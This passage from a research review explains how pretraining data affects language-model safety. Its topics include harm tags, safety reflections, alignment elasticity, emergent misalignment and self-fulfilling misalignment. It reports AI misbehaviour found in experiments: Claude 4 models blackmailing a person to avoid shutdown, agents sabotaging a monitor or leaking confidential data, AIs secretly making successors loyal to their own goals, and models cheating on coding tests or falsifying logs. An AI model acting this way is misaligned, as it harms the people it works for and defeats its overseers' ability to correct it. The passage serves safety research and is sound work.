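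In some versions, the researchers also scattered a special harm tag through harmful documents. The tag makes possible a safety-aware decoding method called SafeBeam. Ordinary decoding samples from the most likely next tokens. With SafeBeam, the model drafts several continuations in parallel. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half most likely to be followed by the harm tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

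The best starting point depended on the way of writing:

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on math | about 20% | 0% |
| Attack with optimized prompts | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on the model predicting the harm tag accurately, and an early start gives the model more practice at this. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it is already good at language, but they haven't tested this.

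An earlier start also means more safety text in total, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. The amount can't explain everything, though, because the models that started at 0% were trained on the most safety text and weren't the safest under ordinary decoding. The base models trained on no safety text were the least safe under the same decoding. They also answered only 6% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the models that started at 0%, so rewriting may have preserved facts that removal lost.

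Safety text can help even when it comes at the end of pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either ordinary web text or safety text. On one set of unsafe requests, refusals later eroded less after safety text than after web text, with scores of 35.7 and 51.2 on a measure of erosion. A single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text reduced erosion just as much on that set.

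### Unsafe behavior from safe data

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) tests whether a model could still learn harmful behavior if a filter removed all harmful text. The paper uses an artificial world with made-up facts about which drugs cause which effects. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as safe, because a patient may need to know it. Naming a drug that causes heart failure when someone asks for one counts as harmful.

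The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on this world and then trained them to refuse harmful requests. They tested the refusals in two ways, by writing the first word or so of the model's answer for it and by fine-tuning the model on harmless data:

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers, first words supplied | Harmful answers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
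| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| All mention of harmful effects removed | near 0 | near 0 |
| Harmful statements removed, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

In the first row, the model had never seen a harmful statement. But it had read that drug B leads to heart failure, and it had learned from harmless examples how to go from an effect back to its cause, so it could get from heart failure to drug B. Removing every mention of a harmful effect prevented this but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

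The last row shows Li, Tang and colleagues' own method. They split the training text into passages of up to about 100 words and use a small classifier to judge whether each one is safe. After every passage they insert a short reflection that labels it safe or unsafe. If the passage is unsafe, they also add a signal to stop writing. Post-training uses the same format, so the finished model keeps checking its own text as it writes. In the artificial world, the method left accuracy on safe questions at 75%.

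They also tested reflections on real web text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained with reflections caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that learned to write them only in post-training, though it raised slightly more false alarms. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while Maini and colleagues' model complied with more than 75%.

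That result depends on the developer controlling the fine-tuning, mixing in a few safety examples and prompting the model to begin with a reflection. When someone with a copy of the model left out both precautions, the rate rose to 79.5%. Self-checking therefore suits a model that stays on a company's servers, but offers little protection once anyone can download and retrain the model.

### Deleting the harmful actions of agents

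Developers increasingly train agents on records of other AI systems at work, and an obvious precaution is to delete any harmful steps first. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this precaution by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 artificial records. In one harmful record, an agent assigned to analyze students' work slowed down an unrelated program that monitored the campus printers.

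Dixit then gave the fine-tuned models a different situation, in which an agent at a company has an opportunity to leak confidential information:

| Records used for fine-tuning | Leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful, with the harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |
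| Harmful | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful actions from the records made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the tendency was spread throughout each record, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of steps, because Gemini had written each one around a harmful plan. But the filter also deleted harmless steps such as checking for permission. This could have taught the model to skip those steps, which may explain part of the effect.

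The effect was also narrow. None of the models schemed in a separate set of tests, and the leaking rates come from a single prompt. The experiment is only indirect evidence about pretraining, because it used fine-tuning and because its data, unlike ordinary web pages, came from a model instructed to misbehave. It is most relevant to developers who put artificial agent records into midtraining. The useful result for them is that generating harmless records from the start worked better than cleaning up harmful ones.

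### What might change in larger models

The largest model pretrained in these studies had 4 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 2 billion. The finding that 10% is the best share of 4chan text comes from one small model and a dataset of a little over 20 billion tokens. AMD's Instella-MoE was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. If 0.6% of those were toxic, that would be about 43 billion tokens, more than Li, Chen and colleagues' whole dataset. A large model might therefore learn a clear concept of toxicity from the abuse that filters miss, and adding more could make it more toxic for no benefit. But if the share of toxic text matters more than the amount, as the experiment with tiny networks might suggest, adding more could still help large models.

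The case for including safety reflections in pretraining may also weaken as models get larger. Li, Tang and colleagues found an advantage at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but models that learned reflections only in post-training quickly got better at classifying unsafe text as their size increased.

These pretraining experiments mostly measured toxic language and compliance with harmful requests, both of which a classifier can often recognize from the text alone. But a classifier without access to the facts can fail to distinguish a lie from a true statement. Marking, rewriting and reflection all depend on a classifier that can recognize bad examples, so they may be much harder to use for honesty than for politeness.

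## Why behavior learned in pretraining survives alignment training

Filters miss some harmful text, and labeling and rewriting keep part of it by design, so a base model usually learns some bad behavior. Alignment training, the part of post-training that deals with values, makes this behavior rare. But it can come back in an unusual context or after a little more training. One explanation is that alignment training makes bad behavior less likely without removing it. Another is that the model tends to revert to what it learned in pretraining because it saw so much more data there than in alignment training. A third is that models learn whole characters in pretraining, including bad ones, and can easily switch between them.

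### A rare component and Bayes' rule

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. A score between −1 and 1 rates each sentence for some behavior, such as politeness, and the model's expected score is the average over the sentences it would write. The probability of any text s is

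P(s) = w · P₋(s) + (1 − w) · P₊(s)

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. After the model has read a context s, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

w(s) = w · P₋(s) / (w · P₋(s) + (1 − w) · P₊(s))

Suppose w is 0.001, and every sentence in the context is ten times as probable under the ill-behaved component. After three sentences, the context is 1,000 times as probable under that component. The new weight is 0.001 × 1,000 / (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999), or about 50%. The next table also shows a component that starts out 1,000 times rarer:

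| Sentences read | Weight, starting at 1 in 1,000 | Weight, starting at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 91% | 1% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |

Making the component 1,000 times rarer only means that it takes three more sentences to reach the same weight. A weight of exactly zero would stay at zero, but training with a KL penalty can't produce one, because its optimum multiplies every starting probability by a positive number. (Filtering the pretraining data tries to keep the component from forming in the first place.)

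Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem with two conditions:

- After any context, the ill-behaved component's expected score is at most −b, for some b above zero.
- In text from the ill-behaved component, the average of ln(P₋/P₊) for the next sentence is always more than g, however long the text already is.

Then for any small number ε, there is a context that brings the whole model's expected score below −b + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

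(1/g) · (ln(1/w) + ln(4/ε))

With w = 0.001, sentences that favor the ill-behaved component ten to one and ε = 0.1, this comes to about five sentences.

By the same rule, a developer's opening instructions and the model's own good replies lengthen the context needed, because they count as evidence for the well-behaved component. Sampling n replies and keeping the best one adds ln(n)/g sentences to that context, which is two sentences for 100 replies in this example.

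### Whether the components can be separated

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama models and traits such as agreeableness. They put the weight w between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion, and found that a typical sentence multiplied the odds of the ill-behaved component by at least 150. For an aligned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the fitted values implied that this component would become dominant after about three sentences, and the model's behavior changed after a similar number.

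The fitted g was about five times as large for the aligned model as for its base model. Alignment training may therefore make bad behavior rarer (a lower w) but also easier for a context to pick out (a higher g), though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. If training cuts w from one in a thousand to one in a million but also doubles g, a context needs as many sentences as before to raise the bad behavior's weight to 50%.

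Wolf and colleagues made these estimates by fine-tuning a copy of the model to behave badly and treating it as the ill-behaved component. They had no way to extract such a component from the original model. One can always write a model's probabilities as a mixture, for example by grouping the training data by source, but a network doesn't store the groups separately. The experiments therefore show that the arithmetic fits two models that the researchers had made different, which is weaker evidence about what a single model contains.

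The theorem also covers only bad behavior that persists once it has started, as a character's behavior does, although Wolf and colleagues summarize it as covering any behavior with a nonzero probability. If each sentence a model writes has a one in a thousand chance of being bad, whatever came before, then no context can make the model worse. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because a component that always behaved badly would have to produce unbroken runs of bad sentences, and the model produces a run of n bad sentences with probability only 0.001ⁿ. The component's weight can't exceed that probability for any n, so it must be zero.

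Context is also weaker evidence if good behavior often occurs in bad surroundings. For example, if the training data contain many polite answers to insults, an insult earlier in the conversation does little to predict which component will generate the answer.

When the theorem's conditions hold, a developer can't guarantee that a model will avoid the bad behavior in every context, because some context will bring it out as long as the component has any weight. The theorem doesn't limit how good the model's ordinary behavior can become. It applies whether the component came from pretraining or from a later stage.

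### The pull of the larger dataset

Bayes' rule applies while the model's parameters stay fixed. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when further training changes the parameters of an aligned model. They argue that language models have elasticity, a tendency to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. Elasticity combines resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original probabilities, and rebound, the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to those probabilities faster when later trained in the opposite direction.

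Their argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text can also compress it. A token with probability p takes about −log₂(p) bits to store, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about 10. Lowering the prediction loss is therefore the same as shortening the compressed text. Ji and colleagues treat training as the compression of several datasets with one shared code of limited size:

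1. The code uses its shortest entries for the strings that are most common in all the data together.
2. The pretraining data are much larger than the alignment data, so they determine most of the code.
3. A small new dataset changes the code slightly. This hardly affects the compression of the pretraining data, but it can make the compression of the alignment data much worse.

Ji and colleagues prove that if the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, the compression of the alignment data changes k times as fast as that of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. If AMD had followed its 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining with 7.1 billion tokens of alignment data, k would be 1,000. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak spring joined to its end. The same force stretches the weak spring much further.

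The proof assumes that string frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items make up much of the total, and that the distribution has the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory. The theorem also describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers train on the alignment data last, and the last data can have an influence out of proportion to their size.

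### Testing resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each one at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' responses (forward) and later versions on earlier versions' responses (backward). Training loss was lower going backward in all 27 comparisons. With Llama 2 7B and a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.159 going backward and 0.202 going forward. In one comparison on truthful answers, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. Part of the gap may arise because the earlier versions' responses, which are used only in the backward direction, are easier to predict.

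To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The examples were positive and negative film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe replies in the other. Models with more positive training started out better, lost their advantage faster and ended up worse after the negative training. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. The researchers think it leveled off because the models were by then close to their pretrained state.

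They also report that rebound grows with model size and the amount of pretraining. The first drop was faster in Qwen models with 7 billion parameters than in those with 4 billion or half a billion. It was also faster in copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than in those saved after 2 or 2.5 trillion. The theory predicts both results, but larger and better trained models may simply learn more quickly from any new examples, including the negative ones. The negative examples also push the model in much the same direction as the supposed pull of pretraining, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

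Harmless data separate them better. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned aligned Llama and Qwen models on 3,000 ordinary instructions, chosen from a set of 15,000 by how strongly each example would change the model. For Qwen, they found:

| Examples used | KL distance from the base model | KL distance from the aligned model | Attacks that succeeded |
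|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest effect | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Medium effect | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |

Before this training, 2.1% of attacks succeeded. The examples with the strongest effect left the model closest to its base model and did the most harm to safety, as elasticity would predict. But when Bach and colleagues checked whether these examples push the parameters back toward the base model, they found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, and only in the last layer. Many of the examples called for very short answers, while aligned models usually give long ones, so this difference in format may explain part of the effect.

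### A pull that works in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a different explanation of rebound. They derive how one step of fine-tuning changes the probability of an aligned reply, and split the change into the effect of the new examples and a pull that depends on the model's current probabilities. If examples don't influence one another, the pull at the next token is proportional to

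−p · Σ_i a_i² + (1 − p) · Σ_i m_i²

Here p is the chance that the reply will be aligned, a_i is the share of aligned replies that continue with token i, and m_i is the share of misaligned replies that do. A negative result means a pull away from alignment.

Suppose a model gives an aligned reply 90% of the time, and its misaligned replies are spread evenly over 100 possible first words. The pull is about −0.90 if every aligned reply starts with the same word, but about −0.09 if the aligned replies are spread evenly over ten first words. So a model that refuses in one fixed phrase should lose its refusals more easily than one that refuses in many ways.

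Experiments with Llama and Gemma models fit this prediction. Models trained on safe replies from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied replies, even when the next round of training used ordinary instructions. In the formula, the size of the pretraining data matters only through its effect on the model's current probabilities.

The pull back toward pretrained behavior also acts on misaligned models. In experiments, models trained to have bad habits lost them within a few steps of training on harmless replies. Bad behavior, like good behavior, is therefore easy to undo.

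However, the models kept a trace of earlier training. The researchers taught models a behavior, trained it away until the models scored about the same as before they learned it, and then taught it again. Models that had spent longer on the first round relearned the behavior faster. Elasticity doesn't explain this, because a model that had returned to its pretrained state would have no trace of the first round. A test of behavior alone can therefore fail to show how close a model is to returning to an earlier behavior.

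### How training on bad code made a model malicious

In the examples so far, the bad behavior returned after a context or training that resembled it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code (as recounted in Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

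Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so it apparently depended on what the code implied about whoever would write it.

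Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect, and the problem also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so fine-tuning doesn't cause it just by weakening alignment.

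Rewards for wrong answers can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, even though a reward carries much less information than a written example. The written reasoning of some of the trained models included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the model already contained.

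They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which separated the model's activity into 2.1 million features. The method had four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it reads pretraining text.
2. Find the 1,000 features whose activity rises most after fine-tuning on bad advice or code.
3. Add each feature to the original model's activity and see whether the model becomes misaligned. Subtract it from the misaligned models and see whether they improve.
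4. Read the texts that activate the features with the strongest effects.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them much less misaligned.

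Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the mixture argument, with training examples in place of context. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad medical advice, so when the model is fine-tuned on such advice, strengthening the malicious character lowers the training loss. That character also has opinions about money, power and people, and the model starts to express them.

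### Whether the characters come from pretraining

A model can acquire traits such as evil and sycophancy early in pretraining, and post-training can weaken them without erasing them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied copies of Olmo 3 7B saved throughout its pretraining. They had each copy write text with and without a trait, and used the average difference in its internal activity as a direction for that trait. Directions extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining could already strengthen a trait. These early directions also strengthened the same traits when added to the finished assistant's activity, although they only loosely resembled the later ones. Preference optimization weakened the evil and sycophantic traits most, but the directions remained usable.

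In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening one persona feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated such features, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful power.

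But fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form or wording of the examples therefore mattered as well as their malicious content. The search used a public collection of web text because the developers of these models haven't disclosed their training data. It can therefore show which texts resemble the features, but not which texts produced them.

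Nadaf tested whether the effect requires a structure that exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct instructions describing the same speaker as either reckless or cautious, then compared the model's activity on identical replies. The differences formed directions in the model's activity that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

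This is good evidence that the fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. But removing the directions also kept the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the test doesn't show what makes the habit spread. Because the model had already been through post-training, Nadaf leaves open which stage of training created the directions.

Two studies suggest that the outcome of narrow fine-tuning depends on what a model has already learned and not just on the bad examples it is trained on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the base model's activity on a question helps predict how aligned its answer will be after fine-tuning. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that the examples that most misalign one model differ from those that most misalign another.

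*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable signature inside a model, and suggests that the behavior may partly reflect quirks of the training data and the choice of tests.

### A limit on alignment, or an easy switch

Emergent misalignment is not evidence that aligned behavior is out of reach. GPT-4o was aligned before fine-tuning misaligned it, and Wang and colleagues quickly realigned it. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the misaligned model's rate of malicious answers to 0.1%. Training on a similar number of examples of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors hadn't fully disappeared after 180 training steps.

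Such quick recoveries may be partly an artifact. *An Emergent Mirage* describes models that seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were similar, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. They still seem to be switching between behaviors they already have, since training could move them in either direction.

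So the experiments show a weakness in how long aligned behavior lasts. A model is hard to rely on if a few hundred examples can undo what it learned from the millions that made it a good assistant.

All these results may have a simpler explanation that makes pretraining less important. Perhaps any recent training is easy to overwrite, whatever the pretraining data contained. If someone fine-tunes a model to write in rhyme, brief fine-tuning on prose will presumably stop it, but that wouldn't show that pretraining had made the model resistant to rhyme. Huang, Chen and Dong's finding that bad habits disappear as quickly as good ones supports this explanation, as does the fact that training on health advice can undo the effects of training on code.

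The reply can't be the whole explanation, because models with different pretraining respond differently to the same later training. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered a topic out of the pretraining data, their models needed far more retraining to learn it than models that had only been trained to suppress it needed to recover it. Maini and colleagues' models kept more of their refusals through later training if their pretraining data had included refusals. Pretraining therefore affects how much later training it takes to bring a behavior back, at least for knowledge and refusals.

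The evidence is thinner for broad misalignment, and one attempt to prevent it by changing the descriptions of AI in the pretraining data failed. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test with a small model and an artificial language. Each task had two valid answers, one of which the researchers arbitrarily labeled misaligned. They pretrained the model on different mixtures of the two, aligned it, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task. A larger share of misaligned answers in pretraining made the misalignment spread more widely when that task was hard for the model, but made little difference when it was easy. Since neither answer was actually harmful, the experiment shows how pretraining can help a behavior spread, but not whether stories about villains make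 a model more likely to behave like them.

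## Pretraining text about how AI systems behave

Web text contains many stories in which an AI lies to its makers or resists being switched off. It also contains a large technical literature that describes these dangers in detail, written by people who want to prevent them. Some researchers suspect that an AI assistant trained on this text will behave like the AI systems described in it. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

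### From a description to a behavior

The suspected process has four steps:

1. In the pretraining data, characters described as AI systems often behave badly.
2. The base model learns this pattern, just as it learns that pirates swear.
3. Post-training or a prompt tells the model that it is an AI.
4. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, the model continues the text the way an AI in its training data would.

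The last step depends on out-of-context learning, where a model acts on statements from its training data that are not in its prompt. For example, a model trained on articles about a fictional robot that speaks only in rhyme might start rhyming when told that it is that robot.

Tice and colleagues define the alignment prior as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when told to act as a particular character. In symbols, it is

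π(b | x, c)

where π is the base model, x is the situation, c is the character and b is the behavior. It is the behavior prior for a situation in which the prompt also says who is acting.

A model's behavior can depend heavily on which kind of character it imitates. Suppose the data contain 900 stories about employees who learn that they will be replaced, and in 2% of these stories the employee sabotages their successor. Another 100 stories are about AI systems in the same position, and in 60% of these the AI system commits sabotage. Sabotage occurs in only 7.8% of all the stories, but a model that copied the frequency for each kind of character would choose it 60% of the time when told that it is an AI.

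A developer could lower that figure to 43% by deleting half of the stories about AI sabotage, because 30 of the remaining 70 AI characters would still commit sabotage. Adding 400 stories about cooperative AI systems instead would lower it to 12%. If the developer deleted every story about AI, the model would have to generalize from something else, perhaps the employees.

### Four versions of one model

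Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained four main versions, which differed in their text about AI:

- The unfiltered model got ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a word list removed most text about AI, and repeats of other documents filled the gap. A term such as "Skynet" was enough to remove a document, and so was a word like "robot" together with one like "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.
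- One model got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose a misaligned action. These made up about 1% of its training data.
- Another got the same amount of synthetic documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action.

The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its own successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Of the 4,174 scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind. The documents, which include news reports and film summaries, describe a similar situation and explain the AI's choice. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks. The researchers held these out, so no documents were written for them.

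The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when told that it was an AI:

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI seems to make a base model make worse choices, since removing it lowered both rates. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Adding bad examples had little effect, perhaps because the web already contains many.

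The 9% is partly a result of the model having read thousands of documents about situations like the ones in the questions. That explanation applies less directly to the 6% on the held-out scenarios, but those scenarios are still fairly close to the training documents, because the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of scenarios from texts about the same risks.

The content of the good examples also mattered. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues tried longer fiction in midtraining, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did. The researchers suggest that too much of the text in novels is plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalize from a kind companion in a story to a decision about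 its own successor.

### After post-training, and some odd results

All four models then went through the same post-training, with demonstrations and preference pairs. When the prompt called the model "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with aligned stories 9% of the time. The difference shrank from 36 percentage points to 25.

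Tice and colleagues also trained models that got the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. Both needed about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding the documents throughout. These are the rates for the scenarios with matching documents:

| Stories added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | | 45% | 34% |
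| None, filtered | | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Aligned | Last billion tokens | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned | Last billion tokens | 74% | 43% |

Late insertion worked nearly as well as insertion throughout, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

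The result for the model that got misaligned stories throughout is harder to explain. It started out worse than the unfiltered model but ended up better, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues compare this to the finding that toxic pretraining data can make a model easier to detoxify. But models that got the misaligned stories late were still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. If knowing about misalignment helps post-training remove it, either the model has to learn about it early or it needs far more than 500 million tokens to do so. The rate for the model that got the stories throughout had also dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned stories stayed the same, and the researchers can't explain why. They trained each version only once, so part of the pattern may be chance.

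Post-training had a weak effect here partly because its safety examples mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size that wasn't part of the experiment, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time with the same prompt, so a rate well below the unfiltered model's 34% is possible by other means.

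The effect of the stories lasted through some kinds of further training. After the finished models were trained on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, they mostly kept the rates they had after post-training. The theory of elasticity would predict that they drift back toward their base models, but they didn't. However, the aligned stories didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

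### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a model that had been through ordinary pretraining. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of the aligned stories, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and the baseline on neither. All three then learned to reason from demonstrations and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the stories.

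On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the model trained on aligned stories did best of the three and the one trained on misaligned stories did worst, as expected. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller.

The order mostly did not hold across seven tests in chat form. One had the models continue real ChatGPT conversations that tend to produce deceptive replies, and another checked whether the models followed OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. On five of the seven, the models with aligned and misaligned stories scored about the same. The model with misaligned stories did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The model with aligned stories did better only on a blackmail scenario.

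Both models scored at least as well as the baseline on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may help by making the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AIs they describe behave well or badly.

The last group of tests gave the models tools and tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests didn't differ significantly. The model trained on aligned stories was best at not falsifying logs and worst at verifying long documents. On most of the chat and agent tests, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the stories did.

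### Why the two studies differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Synthetic documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens, after pretraining |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Demonstrations and preference pairs, some about safety | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
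| Reasoning before an answer | Not trained | Trained, and used in every test |
| Tests | Two-choice scenarios, personality questions | The same scenarios, chat tests, agent tests |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found effects in the same direction on the two-choice scenarios. OpenAI's null results come from its chat and agent tests. Tice and colleagues didn't run most of the chat tests, and their models lacked the skills for the agent tests.

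The best-supported explanation is therefore how much the test differs from the documents. OpenAI used the same three models in every test, and the effect still weakened as the tests became less like the stories. The other differences in the table are not needed to explain that weakening, though they may explain why the effect was smaller on the shared scenarios.

The effect may have been smaller because of reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out. The amount of text may also matter. A model like o4-mini has presumably trained on far more than 550 billion tokens, so 340 million tokens would be a smaller share of its data, and OpenAI says this may not have been enough. But the share can't be the only factor, because 500 million tokens at the very end had the largest effect on Tice and colleagues' base models. OpenAI's models also had less room to improve, because they already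 chose well most of the time. Reasoning before answering may also lead a model to a different choice than it would otherwise make, but neither study tested this separately.

### Stories and a constitution for Claude

Anthropic reported a more favorable result two months later. In 2025, the company had tested its models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically. In the best-known dilemma, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that it will soon be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him.

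In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have spread from training on other skills, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with behavior learned in pretraining. They now favor the third explanation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, whereas the dilemmas involved an agent with tools. In their account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of safety training depended on the name.

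The researchers trained base models on synthetic documents before the usual chat training, to change what the models had learned about AI characters. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Others were fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts and reasons. Training on a large set of both kinds of document lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

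The researchers then gave smaller Claude models reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. Models that had trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, and the documents mostly described single decisions, whereas Anthropic's explained a whole set of principles. But blackmail was also the one chat test on which OpenAI's aligned stories beat its misaligned ones, and OpenAI used nearly the same scenario. Stories about AI may have an unusually large effect on this test because the scenario resembles such a story.

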